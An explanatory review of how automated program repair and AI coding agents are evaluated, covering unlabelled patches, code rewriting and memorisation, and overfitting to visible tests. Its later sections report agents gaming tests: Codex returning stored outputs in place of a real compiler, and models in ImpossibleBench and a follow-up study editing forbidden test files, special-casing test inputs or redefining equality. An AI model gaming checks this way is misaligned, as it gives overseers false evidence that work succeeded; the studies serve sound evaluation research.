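Suppose tool A has $C_A$ patches known to be correct and $U_A$ without a label, and tool B has $C_B$ and $U_B$. If no unlabelled patch belongs to both tools, A's lead lies between

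$$C_A - (C_B + U_B) \quad \text{and} \quad (C_A + U_A) - C_B.$$

A severe version of this test accepts AlphaRepair's and its rivals' "correct" labels but treats every rejected plausible patch as unlabelled. On the older bugs in Defects4J 1.2, AlphaRepair's lead over Recoder then ranges from $74 - 112 = -38$ to $109 - 65 = 44$ bugs, so wrongly rejected patches could account for its small reported lead. On the newer bugs in version 2.0, the range is from $36 - 23 = 13$ to $50 - 11 = 39$, so AlphaRepair would still win even if the researchers had wrongly rejected every one of Recoder's other plausible patches. The same is true of its lead over TBar on that version.

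Nafis applied the method to 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Defects4J bugs, from fourteen set-ups of newer language models. Only 3.9% of the patches lacked a label, but that left 4 of 16 comparisons between patch-selection methods undecided. Counting unlabelled patches as wrong, as researchers often do, would have produced a winner in three of the four. Later evidence confirmed those three winners, but the original labels were not enough to establish them.

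More tests can't settle every open comparison, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right. Suppose two tools are tied, and each has one unlabelled patch. If both patches fail the new tests, the tools remain tied. To break the tie, someone has to show that one of the patches is correct, for example by reviewing it or proving that it behaves like the developer's fix.

Even recorded failures can be wrong. Nafis looked for patches that copied the developer's fix exactly and so should have passed. On bugs for which both models had produced such copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, but only 2.5% of those from RepairLLaMA, a model fine-tuned for repair. Nafis reran 80 failed copies from the archive, and 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. A comparison based on the original records would therefore have understated GPT-4's success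 for reasons unrelated to its patches. Other recorded failures were mostly genuine. In a random sample, 147 of the 152 patches that gave a clear result failed again.

### How repair is done now

Current repair systems combine parts of both older approaches. Developers may fine-tune a large pretrained model on bug-fix pairs, as with RepairLLaMA, or prompt a general model such as GPT-4 without further training. The model usually produces many patches, and developers use a separate rule to choose which one to offer first. That rule can overfit even if the patches come from a broadly pretrained model.

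Nafis tested a learned rule for choosing patches that used each patch's position in the models' lists and which models had produced it. On Defects4J, the rule beat all 16 alternatives once Nafis had gathered more evidence. On two other benchmarks, it lost to simply choosing the most common patch, by about 2 to 8 percentage points on one and 1 to 9 on the other. The rule had been trained only on Defects4J bugs, and what it learned about those models' lists did not carry over.

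Coding agents have changed the task more. An agent searches a whole repository, edits files and runs tests over many steps, so it doesn't need to be told which line is buggy or limit its repair to one place. Researchers often test agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. Its leaderboard counts a patch as successful if it passes the benchmark's tests. Patches can still overfit to those tests, and stronger tests have already changed the order of the leaderboard.

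## Repair when the code is rewritten or the bug is new

Researchers test repair systems for brittleness by rewriting buggy functions without changing what they do, a method called metamorphic testing. As with the altered mathematics problems, they can compare each rewritten bug with its original.

### One bug written two ways

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, discuss a Defects4J bug in another function for the greatest common divisor. Simplified and with different variable names, it begins like this:

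```java
static int greatestCommonDivisor(int x, int y) {
    if (Math.abs(x) <= 1 || Math.abs(y) <= 1) return 1;
    ...
```

The programmer forgot about zero. The greatest common divisor of 0 and 6 is 6, but this function returns 1. So does the following version, with new names and the comparisons turned round:

```java
static int greatestCommonDivisor(int first, int second) {
    if (1 >= Math.abs(first) || 1 >= Math.abs(second)) return 1;
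    ...
```

Inserting `if (x == 0 || y == 0) return Math.abs(x) + Math.abs(y);` before the faulty line repairs the first version, and the same insertion with the names changed repairs the second. If a system reliably finds this repair for the first version but not for the second, it must depend on the names or the order of the comparison.

Rewrites that look harmless can change a program's behaviour. In Java, `a.equals(b)` and `b.equals(a)` usually give the same result, but the second crashes if `b` is `null`. Le-Cong and colleagues therefore ran the developers' tests on the rewritten programs to check that the same tests passed and failed as on the originals.

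### Translation-style systems and unnatural code

In *RobustNPR*, Ge, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether four repair systems could still fix a bug after the code was rewritten, and whether each system's patches for the two versions did the same thing. The systems were Recoder, CoCoNuT, SequenceR and an early translation model by Tufano and colleagues. Even for the best of them, 20.16% of the successful repairs were unreliable.

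A failure matters less if no programmer would write the altered code. Le-Cong and colleagues give the example of renaming `val1` to `b5saeqw1`. After interviewing four senior developers, they called a rewriting unnatural if it made the code harder to read or broke its conventions. Ten other developers then judged 1,098 rewritings of 220 Defects4J bugs, with five judging each rewriting. At least four of the five considered 641 rewritings natural and 214 unnatural, and they were more evenly split on the other 243. Restructured statements had the highest share judged unnatural, at about 62%.

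Le-Cong and colleagues then tested seven repair systems, including translation-style ones such as Recoder and pretrained ones such as InCoder and RepairLLaMA. They gave every system the exact location of the bug and checked by hand whether plausible patches were correct. Natural rewritings changed the outcome for 8.8% to 29.4% of bugs, depending on the system. Some changes were improvements, such as a correct patch where the original code had led to a merely plausible one. A test that uses only bugs the system has already repaired, like the first check by Ge and colleagues, can't detect such improvements.

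Natural rewritings made up 58% of all rewritings and 52.4% of the cases in which a rewriting changed the outcome, so they caused nearly their share of the changes. If every system received every rewriting, an unnatural or disputed one was about 1.3 times as likely to change the outcome as a natural one. Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that unnatural code seriously distorts these tests. Leaving it out makes the tests fairer, but most of the brittleness remains.

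### Seven language models

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested seven language models on Defects4J and on GitBug-Java, a collection of 199 Java bugs from January to October 2023. They used only bugs that can be fixed by changing one function. They applied nine kinds of rewriting wherever the code allowed. Three replaced the names of functions, parameters and variables with synonyms, and the others changed loops, conditions, comparisons and increments.

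Each prompt contained the buggy function, its documentation, a failing test and the error trace from that test. The model had to find the cause and write a repair without being told which line was wrong. De Koning and colleagues ran ten separate prompts for the original and ten for the rewritten version. The three commercial models wrote five patches per prompt and the four open ones wrote one. A prompt succeeded if at least one patch passed all the tests, so these figures count plausible patches.

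The table shows the results on Defects4J for bugs that the model solved at least once in their original form.

| Model | Bugs | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 | 19% |
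| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 | 27% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 56% |

All seven drops were statistically significant, ranging from 4.0 points for GPT-4o (4.1 in the paper's abstract) to 15.98 for Llama 3.1. On some individual bugs, the success rate fell to zero. Claude repaired one bug with all ten original prompts but with none after rewriting, and GPT-4o went from eight successes to none on another. Changes that large are very unlikely to be random variation.

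However, part of the average drop comes from the way De Koning and colleagues selected the bugs. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on every prompt, whether or not the code has been rewritten. It will solve the original at least once in ten prompts with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Among the bugs that pass this filter, the model's average success on the original prompts is 10% divided by 0.65, or about 15%. Its success on the rewritten prompts is still 10%, so it appears to lose five points even though the rewriting had no effect. This bias can't exceed ten points and almost disappears for bugs that a model nearly always solves. It could explain much of StarCoder2's drop, but not all of Llama 3.1's and probably little of Claude's. Choosing the bugs with one batch of prompts and measuring success with another would remove the bias.

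### Which rewritings did the damage

For Claude and GPT-4o, the rewriting most consistently linked to failure was also one of the smallest:

```java
if (a) { ... } else if (b) { ... }
if (a) { ... } else { if (b) { ... } }
```

Java has no separate "else if" construct, so the second line only adds a pair of braces. De Koning and colleagues take models' sensitivity to such changes as a sign that they rely on familiar patterns of code. They say they chose rewritings that developers had rated as natural, but this one is a restructured statement, and the developers in Le-Cong and colleagues' experiment found most of those unnatural.

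Renaming alone seldom had a clear effect, except on Gemma 2. De Koning and colleagues suggest that renaming makes structural changes more harmful, but their figures for the two strongest models don't support this. On their measure, 0.5 means no effect and lower values mean more harm. Claude's value for nested conditions was 0.41 whether or not functions or parameters were also renamed, and GPT-4o's was 0.44 whether or not parameters were also renamed.

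### Are the newer models less brittle?

GPT-4o and Claude lost about 6% of their successes, while Ge and colleagues found 20% of repairs unreliable in the best translation-style system. It is tempting to conclude that the newer models are three times as robust, but the two percentages may not count the same thing. Suppose each bug has five rewritten versions, and each version independently has a 5% chance of defeating the system. The share of failed versions is 5%, but the share of bugs with at least one failure is

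$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

De Koning and colleagues describe the 20% as a share of rewritten cases. Le-Cong and colleagues give a loss of 20% to 35% of bugs in earlier tests of this kind. Ge and colleagues also used two checks to count repairs as unreliable, and De Koning and colleagues used only the first.

Allowing five patches per prompt also makes the commercial models look steadier. If a single patch has a 50% chance of passing, at least one of five independent patches passes 97% of the time. If rewriting the code lowers the chance per patch to 40%, that figure falls only to 92%, so a loss of ten points per patch appears as a loss of about five. The four open models did not get this benefit, so the table also exaggerates their disadvantage.

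The older systems received the exact faulty line, but the seven language models received only the faulty function. An exact location makes repair easier, and it may also make a system depend more on how that line is written. Le-Cong and colleagues concentrated on rewritings that affect the faulty code because Ge and colleagues had found that these have the most effect. De Koning and colleagues rewrote whatever they could in the whole function, including code that may have had little to do with the bug.

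Counting plausible patches, which pass the tests but may not be correct, could also hide a decline in repair quality. If a model gives the developer's fix for the original code but a patch that only passes the tests for the rewritten version, its success rate stays the same. De Koning and colleagues argue that weak tests affect both versions equally, which is reasonable, but they had too many patches to check this by hand.

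The experiment by Le-Cong and colleagues compares the two kinds of system more fairly, because all seven systems were given the same bugs, bug locations and rewritten code. Natural changes to the code affected all seven. The language models that De Koning and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how brittle the strongest current models are.

### Remembered fixes or plain brittleness

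As with reworded prompts, a drop in score after code is rewritten does not by itself show that a model had memorised the original. Earlier studies of language models on rewritten bugs, two of which De Koning and colleagues describe, mostly treated the drop as brittleness. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, attributed lower scores on rewritten Defects4J bugs to a lack of robustness and did not consider contamination. Xue and colleagues (2024) tested open models and proposed undoing the rewriting before the model attempts a repair. Even if this works, it does not show why scores dropped, because restoring the familiar text would help both a model that remembers the fix and one that is merely brittle.

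The bugs in GitBug-Java are newer than those in Defects4J, so their fixes have had less time to spread. After the code was rewritten, Claude's success rate on GitBug-Java went from 68.1% to 68.4%, and GPT-4o's from 50.6% to 52.4%. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 55.3% to 46.7%, which is a larger drop than on Defects4J but not statistically significant. These averages cover only 37, 17 and 15 bugs, so a drop of four or five points could easily go undetected.

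GitBug-Java's bugs are also newer, but the models may have trained on some of the fixes. De Koning and colleagues put the end of the training data at October 2023 for the two OpenAI models and around November 2023 for Claude, and all the bugs date from before then. The difference between the benchmarks is therefore consistent with memorisation on Defects4J, but too uncertain to establish it.

De Koning and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by using the method of Ramos and colleagues to measure each original file's negative log-likelihood, or how improbable the file was under a given model. They could do this only for the four open models, because the commercial models do not give access to the necessary probabilities. For all four, the average drop was largest among the fifth of bugs with the most probable files. Within the more probable half, the correlation between negative log-likelihood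 and the change in success ranged from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 to 0.40 for StarCoder2, though StarCoder2's was not statistically significant.

Gemma 2's correlation of 0.30 means that the bugs' ranking by familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in their ranking by drop, although the paper's abstract calls this link strong. For Gemma 2, Mistral and StarCoder2, the drop grew again among the most surprising files. Memorisation can't easily explain this second rise, which De Koning and colleagues attribute to the models' uncertainty about unfamiliar code.

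Even the link with familiar files has other possible explanations. If a model does better on familiar code, for whatever reason, it has more successes to lose there. Routine code also tends to get a low negative log-likelihood whether or not a model trained on it, and rewriting may hurt by making such code less conventional. Le-Cong and colleagues used the same quantity, under the name cross-entropy, to judge whether a rewriting was natural, with moderate success (a score of 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5). De Koning and colleagues point out that they computed the values on the original code, which the rewriting doesn't affect. That reduces the problem, but the original may still have been unusually conventional.

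Llama 3.1 fits the memorisation explanation least well. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Ramos and colleagues that the model shows only limited signs of having memorised benchmarks such as Defects4J. Yet it had by far the largest drop in points and the weakest link with negative log-likelihood. Brittleness probably explains most of its drop. The evidence of remembered fixes is better for Gemma 2, which had both low negative log-likelihood and large drops on some of the older Defects4J projects.

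### Renaming variables step by step

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Defects4J. They reason that a memorised answer should fail suddenly once the input has changed enough, whereas the performance of a model that has learned a general method should decline gradually. In their repair tests, they gave more and more variables random names over five levels. With $m_k$ for performance at level $k$, and level 0 for the original code, their measure is

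$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_k\,(m_k - m_{k+1}).$$

They treat a high value as a sign of a possible "memorisation advantage", meaning that the model does better on material from its training data than on similar unseen material. These invented results show how the measure behaves:

| Pattern | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
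| Sudden failure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gradual decline | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Poor throughout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Across eight open code models, sensitivity was about 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and 0.5 to 0.8 on the other two repair benchmarks, QuixBugs and ConDefects. Djiré and colleagues think this challenges the common belief that contamination inflates Defects4J scores. But a model that can hardly repair any bugs also gets a low sensitivity, as the last row shows. Djiré and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that a model trained on very many copies of a text might recall it despite considerable noise.

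The ConDefects result is another reason for doubt. ConDefects had the highest sensitivity, with a median of about 0.7, although De Koning and colleagues list it among the benchmarks built from recent code to avoid contamination. Newer models may have trained on it. A simpler explanation, from Djiré and colleagues, is that its bugs require more context. If so, the measure partly reflects how hard the bugs are, and a low value on Defects4J is weak evidence against memorisation.

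The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Djiré and colleagues changed only variable names, and De Koning and colleagues also found that renaming alone seldom did much damage on Defects4J. The larger effects came from structural changes, which Djiré and colleagues did not test. Researchers could separate memorisation from brittleness more clearly by training two models that differ only in whether their training data included the fixes, then testing both on the same rewritten bugs.

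### New bugs and other languages

Tests on rewritten code still use old bugs. Campos and colleagues report that in a 2024 repair competition, the best tool for ordinary Java errors correctly fixed only 5 of 50 previously unseen bugs. This poor result does not show how much of the tools' earlier success came from overfitting to benchmarks, because the organisers also strictly limited computing resources and there was no equally hard set of older bugs for comparison.

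Campos and colleagues tested 13 language models on bugs from Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python projects. When the prompt contained only the faulty function, a different model did best in each language. They conclude that current models do not generalise well across languages. In a second experiment, they gave six of the models 100 bugs per language, with and without the failing test and its error message. The table shows the probability that a single patch from the best model passes all the tests.

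| Language | Faulty function only | Failing test added |
|---|---|---|
| Java | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 19.4% | o3-mini, 48.5% |
| JavaScript | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 9.1% | o3-mini, 51.4% |
| PHP | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 21.1% | o3-mini, 45.0% |
| Python | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.4% | DeepSeek R1 (distilled), 40.1% |

When the prompt included the failing test, results were much closer across the languages, and one model led in three of them. Much of the apparent failure to generalise may therefore have come from missing information about what the code should do. In the first experiment, many Python patches also failed only because of wrong indentation, which is an error in Python but not in the other three languages. The bugs differ between benchmarks, so the results can't isolate the effect of language. Including the failing test also makes it easier to write a patch that passes that test and little else.

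Withholding the bug's location lowered success rates more than changing the language did. Campos and colleagues used an automatic tool to pick the three most suspicious functions for each of the 100 Java bugs and put them in the prompt. Claude 3.7's success rate fell from 19.0% to 2.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 19.4% to 3.3%. The faulty function was among the three for only 28 bugs. For one of the other 72, two models still produced patches that passed every test, which Campos and colleagues attributed to overfitting to the tests.

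## Experiments with visible and held-out tests

A patch that passes every test but changes the wrong function is easy to recognise as overfitted. Most overfitted patches look more reasonable, and finding them usually takes a second set of tests that the repair system did not use.

### Two test suites for student programs

Smith and colleagues needed many buggy programs, each with two thorough test suites. They took the programs from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. Students there had written six short programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers, and could submit each as often as they liked. The researchers collected 998 buggy versions from these submissions. The instructor had written one test suite for each assignment, based on its description. The researchers generated the other mainly by running KLEE on the instructor's own solution. KLEE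 is a tool that searches for inputs that together reach every branch of a program.

The researchers ran two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on the 778 versions that failed some of the instructor's tests. TrpAutoRepair uses the same kinds of change as GenProg but makes only one edit. Each tool had 20 attempts per version with the full suite, and 20 more with each of three smaller samples of it. GenProg patched 59.9% of the versions at least once and TrpAutoRepair 57.1%. With the full suite visible, each tool's median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests, which they had held out.

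A patch that fails a quarter of the held-out tests may still be an improvement if the original program failed more of them. The patches repaired more behaviour than they broke in programs that had failed many visible tests, but in programs that already passed most visible tests, they broke behaviour at least as often as they repaired it. The second result is more worrying because software in everyday use normally passes most of its tests.

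Patches did better on the held-out tests when the tools were given more of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically clear but explained little of the variation between patches. When Smith and colleagues instead gave the tools the generated tests and held out the instructor's, the patches did much worse on the held-out tests. The generated tests reached every branch of the correct solution, so reaching every branch is evidently not enough to produce patches that do well on held-out tests.

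The median program shows why. One student's version returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg, working with the six generated tests, removed one correct condition and in effect added this rule:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one generated test had a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number happened to be the median.

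| Input | Suite | Right answer | Student's version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | Generated, visible | 1 | No answer | 1 |
| (8, 2, 6) | Instructor's, held out | 6 | No answer | 6 |
| (6, 2, 8) | Instructor's, held out | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| (8, 6, 2) | Instructor's, held out | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The patch raised the program's score on the generated tests from five out of six to six out of six, but lowered it on the instructor's tests from six out of seven to five.

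The students overfitted too. Their final versions failed some of the held-out tests, and their results were not statistically significantly different from the tools' results. The students had never read the instructor's tests. An automatic grader told them only how many they had passed, and they could revise and resubmit until that number stopped rising. They were beginners, so the comparison doesn't show how the tools would do against professional programmers.

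One simple remedy, removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches, did not change the results. Another, letting several patches for the same bug vote on each output, brought at most a negligible improvement.

### The same question for language models

Ten years later, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, studied the same question with language models and much larger programs. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of the better SWE-bench tasks. Each task consists of a Python repository and an issue, a written report of a problem.

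Agentless, a repair system that takes a model through a fixed series of steps, wrote a patch for each issue. A separate system, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the same issue. A good test of this kind fails on the original code, which shows that it reproduces the problem, and passes once the problem is fixed. The researchers ran the generated test on the patch and held back the benchmark's own tests to judge the result. They then let the model revise patches that had not passed the generated test, a step they call refinement.

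| Model | Stage | Passed the generated test | Also passed the held-out tests | Failed the held-out tests | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 187 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 127 | 71 | 35.9% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the patches that passed the generated test. The paper defines its overfitting rate as a share of all tasks, but calculates it in this other way. For Claude before refinement, the two versions are

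$$\frac{50}{229} \approx 21.8\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{50}{449} \approx 11.1\%.$$

The first figure corresponds to the share of wrong patches in the earlier comparisons of repair tools, though here the benchmark's tests determine which patches are wrong. The second is how often the whole procedure ends with a wrong patch that looks right.

The word "overfitting" is a little misleading for the first stage. Agentless had used other generated tests to choose among its candidates, but it had not used the tests from e-Otter++. The 50 patches that failed the held-out tests were wrong patches that a single generated test had failed to catch, and they had not been fitted to that test. Such fitting could begin only with refinement.

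### What refinement gained

In refinement, a model examined the test, the patch and the error messages, decided whether to change the code or the test, and wrote the change. If the new pair still did not work, the system kept it only if it had a higher score than the old one:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[\text{test fails on old code}] + \tfrac{1}{3}\,[\text{test passes on new code}] + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{coverage}.$$

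Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if false, and coverage is the share of changed lines that the test runs. A test that fails on both the old and new code and runs 80% of the changed lines scores 0.6. The loop stopped when the test failed on the old code and passed on the new, or after 15 rounds. The score compares the patch with the request in the issue only through the generated test.

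Refinement succeeded on 22 of the 220 Claude tasks whose test and patch had not worked together. Of these 22 patches, 14 or 15 failed the held-out tests (the paper gives both figures). Refinement also succeeded on 22 GPT-4o tasks, and 13 of those patches failed the held-out tests. These failure rates are far higher than before refinement, but every refined task had already had a problem with its patch or test, so a high failure rate was likely even without overfitting.

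The gain in solved tasks was small. By the less favourable count, seven of Claude's 22 refined patches passed the held-out tests. For one of those seven tasks, the patch had passed them before refinement. In two other tasks, refinement turned a patch that passed the held-out tests into one that failed. The net gain was therefore

$$7 - 1 - 2 = 4$$

tasks out of 449, although 22 more patches passed their visible test. Ahmed and colleagues still reach a milder verdict than Smith and colleagues did, because working with generated tests improved the overall result slightly.

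### Why hiding the test did not clearly help

If a model overfits because it can read the test, hiding the test should reduce overfitting. Ahmed and colleagues repeated refinement without showing the model the test, and then also removed the extra information from the prompt, such as the suspected faulty line.

| What the model received | Claude: failed / passed visible test | GPT-4o: failed / passed visible test |
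|---|---|---|
| Test and extra information | 15 / 22 (68%) | 13 / 22 (59%) |
| Extra information only | 13 / 18 (72%) | 12 / 17 (71%) |
| Neither | 8 / 14 (57%) | 11 / 16 (69%) |

Fewer patches passed the test when it was hidden, but the number of correct patches fell along with the number of wrong ones. Claude's lowest failure rate, 57%, is based on only 14 patches and has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so it does not establish an improvement.

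As with the students' automatic grader, the model still learned that its last attempt had failed and could try again. Suppose that each wrong revision has an independent 5% chance of passing a weak test. After 15 revisions, the chance that at least one has passed is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%.$$

A wrong patch can thus get through even if nobody aimed at the test, simply because the loop stops at the first success.

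In another experiment, the researchers gave the models the benchmark's own tests for the reported problem instead of a generated test, and held back the tests that check existing behaviour. Among patches that passed the visible tests, only 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the held-back ones. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the held-back tests no longer checked whether the patch had solved the reported problem. Many tasks remained unsolved even with the benchmark's tests available, and the number solved rose by only about 3%.

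### When the generated test is wrong

A patch may pass the generated test and fail the held-out ones because the generated test requires the wrong behaviour, rather than because the patch is too narrow. For 63% of the tasks, e-Otter++ with Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the developer's fix. For the other 37%, the test either did not reproduce the problem or failed on the developer's fix. A model that changes its code until such a test passes may be moving away from a correct patch.

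This seems to have happened in the two tasks where refinement spoiled a patch. Three of the 22 first patches, those two and one that refinement neither helped nor harmed, had already passed the benchmark's tests, which suggests that the generated tests were at fault. Claude could also have changed the test during refinement, but it changed only the code in 18 of the 22 cases and only the test in three.

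Ahmed and colleagues describe one patch that clearly fit its test. It was meant to fix an issue in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, where double quotation marks turned into single ones when the code handled an empty string. After refinement, the patch called a text-replacement function three times in a row to produce the output that the generated test required. In other cases, the refined code used private methods, which other parts of a program are not supposed to call, to make a test pass. The researchers warn that this could create a security risk.

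Incomplete tests explain some of the remaining failures. On average, the generated tests ran 95% of the changed lines in patches that also passed the held-out tests, and 90% in patches that did not. The difference is small, and a test can run a line without checking that its result is right, as the generated tests for the median program had already shown.

### Programs that are narrow by accident

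A narrow patch can result from an ordinary mistake that the tests miss or from code written only to pass the tests, and the code can look the same in both cases. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies errors in model-written repairs. It has a category for patches that add a special rule for the failing case, but it also lists incomplete repairs and wrong boundary checks among the errors that get past the developers' tests.

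Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked for both kinds in newer coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The agents did not repair bugs but built whole programs from a description, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combined features that the description already required. For each program, the researchers calculated

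$$\text{gap} = \text{share of visible tests passed} - \text{share of held-out tests passed}.$$

Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. Claude Code scored between 43 and 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the system chose which version to develop further. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join two tables, group rows and filter groups, but had separate code for each operation. When a query combined them, the grouping code could not find columns that the join had introduced.

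Zhao and colleagues say the gap measures "reward hacking", which means raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. That term is too strong for the database, and they acknowledge that the agent was not deliberately exploiting the tests. Combining features is harder than building each one, so an agent that did its best would often show a gap too. The worst gaps tended to grow with program size, which fits this explanation.

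In one case, Codex had to write a compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a computer. It instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table and wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognised each test program and returned the stored result. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search system ranked the table version higher because only visible scores counted. Such deliberate exploits were rare among the programs the researchers classified. Separate features that did not work together were a much more common problem.

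Adding visible tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database task, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other programs. Showing a requirement in a test helps an agent that can meet the requirement but had no reason to check it, and does little for an agent that can't meet it.

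Careful human supervision does not remove the problem either. The researchers also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision, using a well-known collection of over 900 test programs to check its work. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The collection used during development had tested whether valid programs ran correctly, but not whether invalid ones caused an error.

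### Tests that no correct program can pass

It was clear how the table of stored outputs worked, but in most cases someone has to read the code and judge. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this judgement by using tests that contradict the task description. A program that follows the description must fail these tests, so any program that passes has not followed it.

They built such tasks from 103 hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In one version, they changed a single expected value. For example, one function has to count the numbers from 10 to 20 that are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. The correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test expected 3. In the other version, they added a check that contradicted an existing one, so the same call had to return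 two different values.

The models could read and change the test files but were instructed not to modify the tests. The strict prompt used for the main results also told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with a contradiction. It passed 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong value.

Zhong and colleagues call this cheating and found that models did it in four ways. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the test input, counted the test's calls to a function so that it could return different answers, or changed what "equal" meant. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so it passed two contradictory checks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests when these contained a contradiction,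 while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Repairing a plainly wrong test can be sensible in ordinary work, where it has not been forbidden.

The prompt made a large difference on short problems and a smaller one on repositories. The table shows what share of the tasks with contradictory checks each model passed.

| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems, either of two loose prompts | Over 85% | Over 85% | – |
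| Short problems, strict prompt | 1% | 33% | – |
| Repositories, looser prompt | 66% | – | 55% |
| Repositories, strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Repositories, strict prompt and a way to stop | 9% | 12% | Much smaller effect |

The loosest prompt asked the model to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The second loose prompt left out the request to pass the tests, but the rate stayed above 85%. The last row refers to a phrase the model could submit to hand the task to a person and end the attempt. Without this option, a model that failed had to keep submitting. Letting models submit repeatedly raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

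Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. This can be reconciled with the seemingly conflicting results of Ahmed and colleagues, because a model can hardly guess that a test requires 3 where the right answer is 2, but many wrong patches can pass an ordinary weak test by accident. Hiding tests is therefore a good defence against code written for a particular test but a poor one against weak tests. It also lowered the success rate on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided this drop and stopped models from editing the tests, which helped most with Opus 4.1, but models could still write code for a particular test input.

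The exact rates for SWE-bench are somewhat uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of the 348 tasks with one wrong value and 66 of the 348 with a contradiction because the alterations had broken the test files, some of which did not compile. A broken file could lower the measured rate by making a task impossible to pass, or raise it if a model repaired the file and then passed, so the direction of the error is unclear.

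### Newer models and a clearer instruction

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tried the same idea on newer models with 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the description. In one task, a function had to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a test required 100 °C to equal 210 °F, not 212. The researchers told the models to follow the description and not to change the test file, and that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

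| Model | Attempts counted as cheating | Of these, edited the test file | Clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

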